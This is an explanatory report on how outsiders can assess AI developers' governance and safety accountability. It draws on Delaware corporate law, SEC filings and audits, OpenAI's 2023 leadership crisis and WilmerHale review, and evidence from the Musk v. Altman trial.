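# How outsiders can judge an AI company's leadership stability and safety accountability: disclosures, board records, audits and independent reviews

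## What outsiders want to know about an AI company, and the records that could tell them

A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their executives and directors decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it. Other firms build products on these systems, governments buy and regulate them, and a large part of the public uses them. Very few of these outsiders can watch a board choose a chief executive or a safety team approve a release, so they have to judge from records such as announcements, filings, minutes, test reports and lawsuit exhibits.

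Outsiders mostly want such records so they can judge a company's leadership stability and safety accountability. Leadership is stable if the people and bodies that control the company are likely to stay in place, and if any change would follow known rules. A company is accountable for safety if someone can find out who made a safety decision, on what evidence, and what happens if the decision was wrong.

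A company can have stable leadership but poor safety accountability, or the reverse. Suppose a founder has run an AI company for ten years and holds most of the votes. Customers can be fairly sure who will be in charge next year. But if one of the company's models helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, they may never learn who approved the model's release or which test results that person had read. Another company might name the executive who signs off each release and publish the evidence, yet its board could still dismiss the chief executive without warning, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) traces that episode from his removal to his return five days later.

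### What partners, regulators and the public need

Investors in an AI company, cloud suppliers that have built data centres for it, and banks that run their customer service on its model have all made plans that a change in leadership can disrupt, so they need warning. Some investors get that warning through the board. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms that back a startup typically take board seats, which give them a say in hiring and firing senior managers. Customers have no seat and learn of changes from the news, when the public does.

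Partners have a stake in safety decisions too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues for independent checks on AI developers, points out that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying the most advanced models. A business that deploys one may find out only after an accident that a court considers it negligent. The paper also describes adverse selection. If buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careless one can make the same promises at lower cost.

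Regulators who want to fine a company or take it to court have to show what it promised, what it did, when, and who was responsible. A dated statement that staff ran a particular test before a release is useful for this because regulators can check it against the test logs, whereas a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously is too vague to disprove.

The public has the most difficulty getting information it can check. Brundage and colleagues observe that published information rarely includes the exact conditions of a safety test, or any sign of whether the company softened or held back bad results. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a chemical weapon would itself help someone make one. They propose that independent experts see the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Several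 of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so readers may want to give their support for this remedy slightly less weight.

### Who decides inside a company

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so most of the terms used here come from Delaware law. A board of directors is the group with final authority over a company. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. Unless the company's charter or bylaws set other numbers, a majority of the directors makes a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote), and a majority of those present decides. Under these defaults, four directors on a board of seven can hold a valid meeting, and three of them can carry a decision such as dismissing the chief executive.

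Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. A charter can change this, for instance by letting one class of shares elect its own directors, whom only that class can then remove without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust, has power over a majority of the company's board seats through special shares of this kind. Judging leadership stability therefore requires knowing the charter's terms as well as who holds the shares.

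*The Delaware Way*, an explainer from the State of Delaware, describes two duties that directors owe the company and its shareholders. Under the duty of loyalty, directors must not put their own interests ahead of the company's, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that the company obeys the law. Under the duty of care, they must inform themselves before they decide. How closely a court examines a decision depends largely on whether the directors had a personal interest in it. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted in good faith and with due care. If most of them did have a conflict, the rule may not protect the decision, and the directors will generally have to show that the deal was entirely fair to the company. A breach of the duty of care typically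 requires gross negligence, and a company's charter can free directors from paying damages even for that, though not for disloyalty.

In a dispute over care, a court looks at how long the directors had to decide, what they read, how critically they read it, and whether they took expert advice. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or from experts chosen with reasonable care. A board that approved a dangerous release relying on a mistaken safety report could therefore have a good defence, and an outsider looking for the person responsible would have to find out who wrote the report.

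An independent director has no job at the company and no financial or personal tie to it or its executives that could sway their judgement. Independent directors matter most when a colleague stands to gain from a deal, because their informed approval can protect the deal from challenge in court.

A board committee is a group of one or more directors to whom the board delegates part of its work. It can exercise nearly all the board's powers, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve most matters that legally require a shareholder vote. Each company decides whether to have a safety committee and what power to give it. Fan and Nguyen want to amend corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Such a rule would at least establish where safety decisions come before directors, but it would not by itself let outsiders see what the directors did.

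Minutes, the official record of a board or committee meeting, should show what the directors did. Delaware companies must assign an officer to keep them, but their quality varies. The law firm Duane Morris warns that companies too often treat minutes as an afterthought and produce something that hardly counts as a record when a court reads it. Directors can also act without meeting if they all consent in writing. The company then files the consents with the minutes, but there may be no discussion to record.

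Two other forms recur among AI companies. The first is a nonprofit parent, a charity that controls a for-profit company, usually through shares or a right to appoint its directors. Nobody owns a charity, so no shareholder can complain that it gave up profit for its mission. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires directors to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The duty is hard to enforce. Directors satisfy it if their decision was informed, free of personal interest and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgement would approve it. Customers and the general public cannot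 sue over how directors strike the balance. Shareholders can, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, individually or as a group. In a private company worth $100 billion, that is a stake of about $2 billion. Once the company's shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough, so far more shareholders can sue.

A PBC must also report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years. The report must include the company's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well it met the objectives. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

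### Where the records come from

Most of what the public reads about an AI company comes from the company itself, including blog posts, interviews, its safety framework and its system cards. The safety framework is the company's published rules on which risks it tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides. A system card is a report that accompanies a model and describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Unless the law requires otherwise, the company chooses the subject, timing and wording of what it publishes.

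Companies have less choice about what they disclose in filings required by law. For example, companies with publicly traded shares must file Form 8-K with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after important events, in most cases within four business days. According to *How to Read an 8-K*, by the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, a company must disclose when its chief executive retires, resigns or is dismissed. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must also describe the disagreement and include in the public filing any letter the director supplies about it. Outsiders can therefore learn more from the filing when a director resigns in protest than when a chief executive leaves.

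Form 8-K also covers a change of financial auditor. If the former auditor had said it could no longer rely on what management told it, the company must disclose that. The rule applies only to accountants, so an outside safety tester who quit for the same reason would not trigger it. Companies whose shares do not trade publicly generally do not file 8-Ks.

Board papers, which include minutes and the material directors received before acting, give more direct evidence of how a decision was made. A shareholder of a Delaware company has a limited right to inspect them. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter requires a sworn written demand, made in good faith and for a purpose reasonably related to the person's interest as a shareholder, that describes the records with some precision. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder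 can apply to Delaware's Court of Chancery. The court will rarely go beyond the formal papers. To get other records, such as executives' emails, the shareholder normally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those particular records are essential. Regulators, customers and journalists cannot use this procedure unless they own shares.

After a crisis, a board may hire a law firm to find out what happened. The lawyers can interview staff and read internal messages, so their findings may be the best account anyone will have. But their client normally decides whether anyone else can read those findings.

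Audits and outside evaluations bring in people who do not work for the company. Their access to confidential material usually depends on a private contract, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms.

Finally, some records become public against the company's wishes. In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, a process known as discovery, and some of those documents become public as exhibits. Other records are leaked. This material is unusually frank because people tend to write emails and private notes with no outside reader in mind. It is also selective, because a lawyer or leaker chose it to make a point.

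### Five questions to ask of a record

Origin alone does not settle how far to trust a record. Five questions help:

1. Who wrote it?
2. What could the writer see?
3. What could the writer or the company withhold?
4. Who may read it?
5. What happens if it is false or missing?

It matters who writes a safety assessment because a developer that judges its own model is also competing to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Outsiders face less of that pressure but may have limited access. For example, someone who tests only the public product will miss a more dangerous model that the company uses internally.

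A shareholder who wins the right to read board minutes may still receive them with passages blacked out, because the company can redact whatever does not specifically relate to the shareholder's purpose. The company can also impose reasonable confidentiality terms, so the minutes may not reach other people who need them. Developers often have considerable influence over the timing and scope of outside assessments, and over what gets published.

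The penalty for a false statement depends heavily on where it appears. One in an SEC filing can lead to government action and investor lawsuits, while a vague or mistaken blog post may lead only to embarrassment. Missing records matter too. If a Delaware company has no minutes of a meeting, the Court of Chancery can order it to hand over whatever served the same function, but only to a shareholder who has met the other conditions and only as far as that shareholder's purpose requires. For many safety decisions at a private company, no comparable rule gives outsiders a substitute for a missing record.

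### Disclosure, evaluation, review and audit

Companies and journalists often use "disclosure", "evaluation" and "review" loosely, and a reader who confuses them can end up trusting a company for the wrong reason. Suppose a developer publishes a claim that its safeguards stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. That claim is a disclosure. If testers then send the model a few thousand requests for attack code and count how many it refuses, they have carried out an evaluation. A review would look back at the decision to release the model and establish who approved it, what test results they had and whether they followed the company's own rules.

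In an audit, an independent party examines something against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion others can rely on. For an AI developer, the criteria would come from its own safety framework, a law or an industry standard, and the auditor would check whether the tests, safeguards and approvals they call for exist and work across the company. Brundage and colleagues divide this work into verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation, which in their usage covers organisations as well as models.

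Evaluations can be useful on their own. Before some releases, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But a good test result for a model is little evidence of whether thieves could steal it, or whether managers would have taken a bad result seriously. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge the whole from a check on one part.

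Even a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because models and the software around them change so often. The same authors therefore want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors would need the highest level to rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, the authors judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

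## OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis and the review that produced no written report

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 its nonprofit board still controlled the business that had launched the chatbot ChatGPT the year before. Three of the board's six members worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and researcher. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company.

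### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman and announced the decision in a post on OpenAI's website. The only reason it gave was that he had been "not consistently candid" with the directors, which had hindered their work. Fan and Nguyen report that Brockman was not part of the meeting, which left the decision to the other four directors. The board removed Brockman as chairman but kept him as president, and he resigned the same day.

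Few people had any warning. Brockman said the only manager who knew in advance was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board named interim chief executive. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, heard only at the last minute. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said he had been "very stunned". The post was the only information customers and the public had.

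On Saturday, news outlets citing unnamed sources reported that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On Sunday, OpenAI instead named Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Murati returned to her old job. The company had had three chief executives in three days, and customers who relied on press reports rather than official announcements would have expected Altman to return.

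Microsoft announced on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone, unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. The letter also called for two new lead independent directors and named Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd. Outsiders could now see that OpenAI might lose almost all its staff, but they still didn't know what Altman had allegedly been less than candid about.

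Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. He and Brockman returned to their jobs on Wednesday, but not to the board. Taylor became chairman of a new three-member board, with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director who stayed on.

Stock-market rules would not have helped outsiders much. OpenAI was a private company, so it did not have to file a Form 8-K. Because of Thanksgiving, even a listed company would normally have had until Friday 24 November to file one, two days after Altman returned.

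OpenAI's governing documents gave the directors the power to dismiss Altman, but the directors could not keep him out once the staff were ready to follow him to the company's largest investor. Anyone judging OpenAI's leadership stability in early November needed to know how much the company depended on Altman personally, which charters and bylaws do not record.

Because the board explained so little, others offered their own explanations. Fan and Nguyen cite one unnamed source who attributed the dispute to a clash of cultures, with Altman and Brockman favouring commercial products and Sutskever and his allies favouring the nonprofit mission. After leaving the board, Toner rejected a related theory, writing that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

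### The WilmerHale review

The directors who had dismissed Altman demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving, according to the journalist Ronan Farrow in an April 2026 interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Taylor and Summers chose the firm after interviewing several, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023). Two senior partners, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, led the work.

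Neither Taylor nor Summers had taken part in the dismissal, so they were better placed to oversee the review than D'Angelo, who had been on the old board. But both got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, and the employees who demanded his return had asked for Taylor by name. They also had to stabilize the company, and a finding that Altman had repeatedly misled the old board would have made that harder. These circumstances are a reason to want to see the lawyers' reasoning, though they don't show that Taylor or Summers influenced the outcome.

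OpenAI announced the outcome of the review on 8 March 2024, followed by a short summary of the findings. The law firm WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses. The firm examined management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board, and others it found itself.

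WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

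That last phrase means only that the board was free to keep Altman. It leaves open whether dismissing him was reasonable and whether he had misled the directors. Some journalists read more into it. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips*, reported that the review had found the board should not have fired him. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the review had cleared him of any wrongdoing that would have mandated his dismissal, which is closer to the text but still sounds like an acquittal.

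WilmerHale also found that the directors had not dismissed Altman because they feared that OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or that it was developing them too fast. Nor had they acted over the company's finances or over what it had told its investors, customers and partners. For an investor or customer, this was probably the most reassuring part of the summary. But the list omits Altman's statements to the board, which were the subject of the old directors' complaint.

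WilmerHale concluded that the post of 17 November had accurately recounted the board's decision and its reasons, so the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he had not been candid with them. The summary contains no finding on whether they were right. In the post, the old board also claimed to have followed "a deliberative review process", but WilmerHale found that it had acted without a full inquiry. WilmerHale's two findings can both be true if it was vouching only for the board's reasons and not for its description of the process, but OpenAI did not explain this.

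According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor told reporters on a call that the review had concluded the old board acted in good faith, a phrase that is not in the summary. He also described a breakdown of trust with both Altman and Brockman, whereas the summary mentions only Altman. Outsiders had no fuller document to check whether Brockman's conduct had been part of the problem.

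After the review, the board unanimously backed both men and gave Altman back his seat. It elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. It also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened the company's conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created more board committees. Partners could reasonably conclude that the directors were unlikely to remove Altman again soon. But the announcement did not give the terms of the new rules, so partners could not tell whether a future board would have to investigate, or hear the chief executive's side, before dismissing him.

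### What The New Yorker reported in 2026

In describing WilmerHale's review, OpenAI wrote only of findings, a summary and several briefings to the special committee. Some journalists nonetheless believed in 2024 that WilmerHale had written a full report and that OpenAI was keeping it private. OODA Loop, for example, told readers that the lawyers had submitted their report and that OpenAI had not published it.

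In April 2026, Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, based on internal documents and interviews with more than 100 people. They reported that WilmerHale had never produced a written report. In the interview about the article, Farrow said they had confirmed that the findings were given only in oral briefings, and that the public received only a press release of about 800 words. He said many legal experts he spoke to found this extraordinary.

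The reporters also obtained the memos Sutskever compiled for the board before the dismissal. According to Techzine, the memos drew on about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, and the first item in one of them was "Lying". They included allegations that Altman had offered the same job to two people, given conflicting accounts of who would appear in a livestream, and lied about safety protocols. Sutskever concluded that Altman should not be in charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual work a person can.

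In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview with both reporters, Marantz said they had found many small episodes rather than a single piece of decisive evidence. Sutskever and others believed these episodes added up to a pattern. This may help explain why the old board said so little in public. A list of minor incidents is hard to defend in a press release, and any one of them might look trivial by itself. But the lack of decisive evidence also makes the missing report more important, because the only way to assess an alleged pattern is to examine each episode and hear the other side.

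Sutskever chose the material in his memos to persuade his fellow directors, so they are not a neutral record. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the reporters, Farrow and Marantz, also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research leader, and that both Amodei and Sutskever later founded AI companies. Rivalry does not easily explain what Sutskever wrote in 2023, though, because he was still at OpenAI. Farrow also warned that competitors had been spreading claims about Altman's private life for which he and Marantz found no evidence.

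WilmerHale found that the old board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. The memos make that finding harder to interpret, because the board may have believed that Altman had lied about safety protocols. One possible explanation is that the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them but weren't worried that any particular product was dangerous. A lawyer could fairly call that a loss of trust rather than a safety concern. The distinction matters less for safety accountability, because a board can't oversee safety checks if it gets false information about them. Outsiders have only the summary to read, so they can't tell whether WilmerHale investigated this allegation or, if it did, what it concluded.

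Techzine also reports that six people involved in the review thought it was designed to limit transparency, and that it ended without clear findings on the allegations about Altman's integrity. Their names are not public, and people who disliked the outcome would have a motive to criticise the process. But the published summary supports the second complaint, because it contains no finding on whether Altman was honest with the board.

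The special committee had defended the review when it ended. OpenAI's summary says the committee gave WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive inquiry, and that many employees, as well as current and former directors, cooperated. Taylor told reporters that the cause of the crisis was "simply a breakdown in trust". The number of documents and interviews suggests that the lawyers gathered a good deal of evidence, but this does not resolve the complaint about transparency, which concerns what happened to the evidence afterwards.

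Altman spoke to the two reporters more than a dozen times. By Farrow's account, he acknowledged having had some problems like those his critics describe, traced them to being a people pleaser, and said he had changed over time. He said his positions on AI had shifted partly because he needed to adapt to new circumstances. Tech Brew quotes him as telling the reporters that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". He partly conceded the criticism of his general habits, but that does not settle whether he misled the board on any particular occasion in 2023.

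### Why a board might not want a written report

Boards have ordinary reasons to keep such investigations private. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that they like to use law firms because attorney–client privilege protects what the lawyers find. The privilege usually allows a company to withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to obtain legal advice. If the company publishes the lawyers' report, it may lose some of that protection, and an opponent in court may then demand the interview notes behind the report. De Bretteville added that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest.

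A candid report would also help anyone thinking of suing, since it would set out the company's failures with dates and names. Witnesses might hold back if they expected to be quoted. This must have been a concern at OpenAI, where the lawyers were asking employees about a chief executive who had just regained power over their careers.

Legal privilege and witness confidentiality are mainly reasons not to publish a report, but OpenAI's lawyers did not write one at all. Privilege covers confidential documents as well as conversations, and a report can leave out witnesses' names. Keeping the findings oral does give a company extra protection, because there is no document to leak or for a court to order released. But it also means nobody can consult the findings later. The three directors who joined in March 2024 had no report to study, and neither will their successors. If a regulator asks what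 WilmerHale concluded about a particular allegation, it will have to rely on people's memories and whatever notes they kept.

Secrecy also undermines one purpose of such a review, restoring confidence. While the review was under way, Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Law that it felt "more like a showpiece" for investors and employees. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought regulators' interest in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft might push the company to be more open, because secrecy would make it look as if it had something to hide.

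Other boards have published far more. Farrow pointed out that WilmerHale's own investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two American companies that collapsed after accounting frauds in the early 2000s, each led to hundreds of published pages. The bank Wells Fargo is a closer comparison because the wrongdoing there involved management and culture more than accounting. To meet sales targets, its employees had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. In April 2017, the bank's independent directors published a report of more than 100 pages, prepared with the law firm Shearman & Sterling.

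Readers of the Wells Fargo report could find several things that are missing from OpenAI's summary:

- a dated account of how the problem grew and who raised it
- the conduct of individual executives, including the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and the head of the retail bank, Carrie Tolstedt
- what the legal, personnel, risk and audit departments knew
- what managers told the board and when
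- the causes the directors identified, and the pay they took back from executives

The part about the board is especially useful for judging accountability. The directors reported, for instance, that they learned only in September 2016, from the bank's settlements with the authorities, that it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over improper sales. A reader can check this against board papers and ask why managers had not told them the number. OpenAI's summary contains no comparable statement about what Altman told the old board.

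Wells Fargo had less to lose than OpenAI by explaining what had happened. It was a listed bank that had already paid penalties and faced hearings in Congress, so the basic facts were public. OpenAI was a private company, and no authority had found that it had broken the law. These differences are a fair reason to expect a shorter and more heavily edited report from OpenAI, but they don't explain why even the directors received nothing in writing.

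### What Microsoft could find out

Microsoft had more money and bargaining power than any of OpenAI's customers, so its experience gives some idea of how much a partner can learn. In November 2023, it had no board seat and almost no warning of Altman's dismissal. It could still influence what happened next because, unlike most partners, it could offer jobs to Altman and the entire staff.

After Altman's return, OpenAI gave Microsoft an observer seat on the new board. Observers can usually attend meetings and read many of the board's papers, but they can't vote. If Microsoft had held the seat a few weeks earlier, it might have noticed the directors' unease, but boards can meet without observers, and the previous board kept its plans even from its own chairman. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its ties to OpenAI.

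Later contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI deal with a different risk. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and revenue were to last only until OpenAI achieved AGI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early. Under the terms the companies announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. This is a real check, because OpenAI could no longer decide the matter alone, but it covers only that question. The companies did not mention any right for Microsoft to see board papers or to receive notice before a change of chief executive.

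A dispute in early 2026 showed that even a partner with a detailed contract can be left uncertain. Farrow told WNYC Studios that OpenAI had announced a deal with Amazon for tools to build AI agents the same day it reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights to provide certain models. Microsoft executives told the reporters privately that the two commitments conflicted, and Microsoft was reportedly considering a lawsuit. Microsoft later indicated publicly that it believed OpenAI understood its legal obligations. A smaller partner with a similar worry would probably have to rely on OpenAI's word or go to court.

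### The five questions applied to OpenAI's summary

The special committee released the summary, although much of the press coverage attributed it to WilmerHale. No lawyer's name appears on it. The lawyers reviewed thousands of documents, spoke to the main witnesses and then briefed the committee orally. The summary is therefore a client's short account of what its lawyers told it, and readers cannot tell what was lost or softened in the briefing or the summary.

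OpenAI could withhold almost anything, but the summary it published wasn't simply a defence of the current management. OpenAI reported that the old board had acted without a full inquiry, which was unflattering to directors who had mostly left. It also reported that they had acted within their discretion, which gave Altman's supporters less than they might have wanted. But the summary contains no example of the conduct that destroyed the old board's trust, and the public had to wait two years for journalists to describe the memos.

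Anyone can read the summary, but only the people WilmerHale briefed, and anyone they told, had access to the fuller findings. If the summary is misleading, that would be hard to prove. OpenAI did not file it with a securities regulator, and no rule required an outsider to check it. An investor who felt deceived could try to sue, but would first have to establish what WilmerHale had concluded, with no written report as evidence. Lawyers could also question the people involved under oath, as Elon Musk's lawyers later did in his case against Altman and OpenAI.

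## Musk v. Altman and the board records that lawsuits bring out

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, and in August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in California. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. Musk accused them of turning a charity he had funded into a business that made its leaders rich. His claims were breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping gains that fairly belong to someone else). According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), he wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director. With that much at stake, OpenAI's partners had to take the case seriously whatever they thought of Musk.

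OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and had himself joined discussions about a for-profit subsidiary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

### A verdict about timing

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. OpenAI had argued that Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* lists the resulting cut-off dates for his three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jurors found that any harm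 to him had occurred before those dates.

The verdict form required jurors to decide first whether the claims were filed too late, and to stop there if they were. The jurors found the claims late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose or whether Microsoft had helped it do so, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, points out. The verdict made Altman's position safer, but it is not evidence that he or OpenAI behaved properly.

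Musk said he would appeal. Some headlines described the appeal as already under way, including The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), whose text reports only that he had announced one. A party normally has to wait until a whole case is over before appealing, and Musk's and xAI's competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still open, as were OpenAI's counterclaims. On 19 May Musk asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. According to Mondaq's commentary, which follows the case into August 2026, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still described the appeal as something Musk had said he would bring. xAI has an appeal under way against OpenAI in a different case, about trade secrets.

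The judge appointed a mediator in July, and a settlement could end the dispute before a higher court considers the verdict. The judge has suggested that Musk would have a hard time on appeal, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, as quoted in Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

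### What came out in court

Outsiders learned much more from the evidence than from the verdict. Hundreds of pages of emails, messages and company papers became public as exhibits. Both sides entered the same text messages between Mira Murati and Satya Nadella from the five days of the 2023 crisis. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The parties also signed a list of 56 undisputed facts about OpenAI's corporate history, donations, directors and investors. The list is probably the most reliable document in the case, since each side had good reason to object to any errors.

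The most important new evidence for judging OpenAI's leaders concerned their personal finances. On 12 May, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in companies that had done business with OpenAI, worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. Altman also had $633 million in the payments company Stripe, $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs, and $3.2 million in the chip maker Cerebras. Reuters names nine companies, including Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by the end of 2025.

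Brockman testified on 4 May that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026) reported this along with financial ties to Altman that the public had not known about. Brockman also said he had invested none of his own money in the company, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, his stake would be about 3.5% of the company. A week later, Ilya Sutskever put his own stake at roughly $7 billion.

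Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he confirmed in court an indirect interest through the startup investor Y Combinator. His lack of shares can make a conflict of interest worse, though people sometimes take it as reassurance that he is not in it for the money. If OpenAI overpays a supplier, Brockman's shares lose some of their value, while Altman loses little and gains if he owns part of the supplier. This doesn't show that OpenAI overpaid anyone, but it does mean that the other directors needed to know about his holdings before they approved a deal.

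### Altman's account of the recusals

Altman denied the accusation of self-dealing and testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in. Molo questioned him about three of those companies.

Altman first invested in Helion in 2015 and was friends with its founders. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement on future energy supplies in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026 while the companies were discussing a larger deal.

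His account may be accurate, but Altman stepped aside only after recommending the deal to people who knew he ran the company. Recusal from a vote does not remove his influence, and directors may be reluctant to question a price if they think the chief executive cares about the result.

Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations for OpenAI's May 2024 agreement to use content from Reddit. Altman's Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when the company went public earlier that year. He replied that the board was to approve any final terms and that he had other people in the room with him, and he called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". But someone who is in the room has not recused himself from the negotiations, as most people understand the word. By Altman's description, the safeguard was board approval, so its value depended on what the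 other directors knew about his shares and whether they had another offer to compare with the Reddit deal.

Minutes of the meetings on Helion and Reddit should show who was present, who left the room, what the directors learned about Altman's stake and how they voted.

The third company, Cerebras, had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, according to Reuters. Altman's $3.2 million stake was small by his standards and seems unlikely to have decided the matter for him. How many other people at OpenAI owned shares matters more. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades the company's conduct since its 2025 restructuring, claims that Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also held some. If D'Angelo did, there was one fewer independent director to approve the deal. The website puts the contract at $20 billion, twice Reuters' figure, though the two figures may cover different parts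 of the arrangement.

The campaigners also point to Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's official "Frontier Partners" and whose chief executive, Bret Taylor, is OpenAI's chairman. They call all these dealings a pattern of self-dealing. Altman's testimony and the list of his holdings support a narrower conclusion, that he had money on both sides of several deals and says he took steps to manage the conflict. To show self-dealing, the campaigners would need evidence that he or his colleagues used their positions to get terms OpenAI should have refused.

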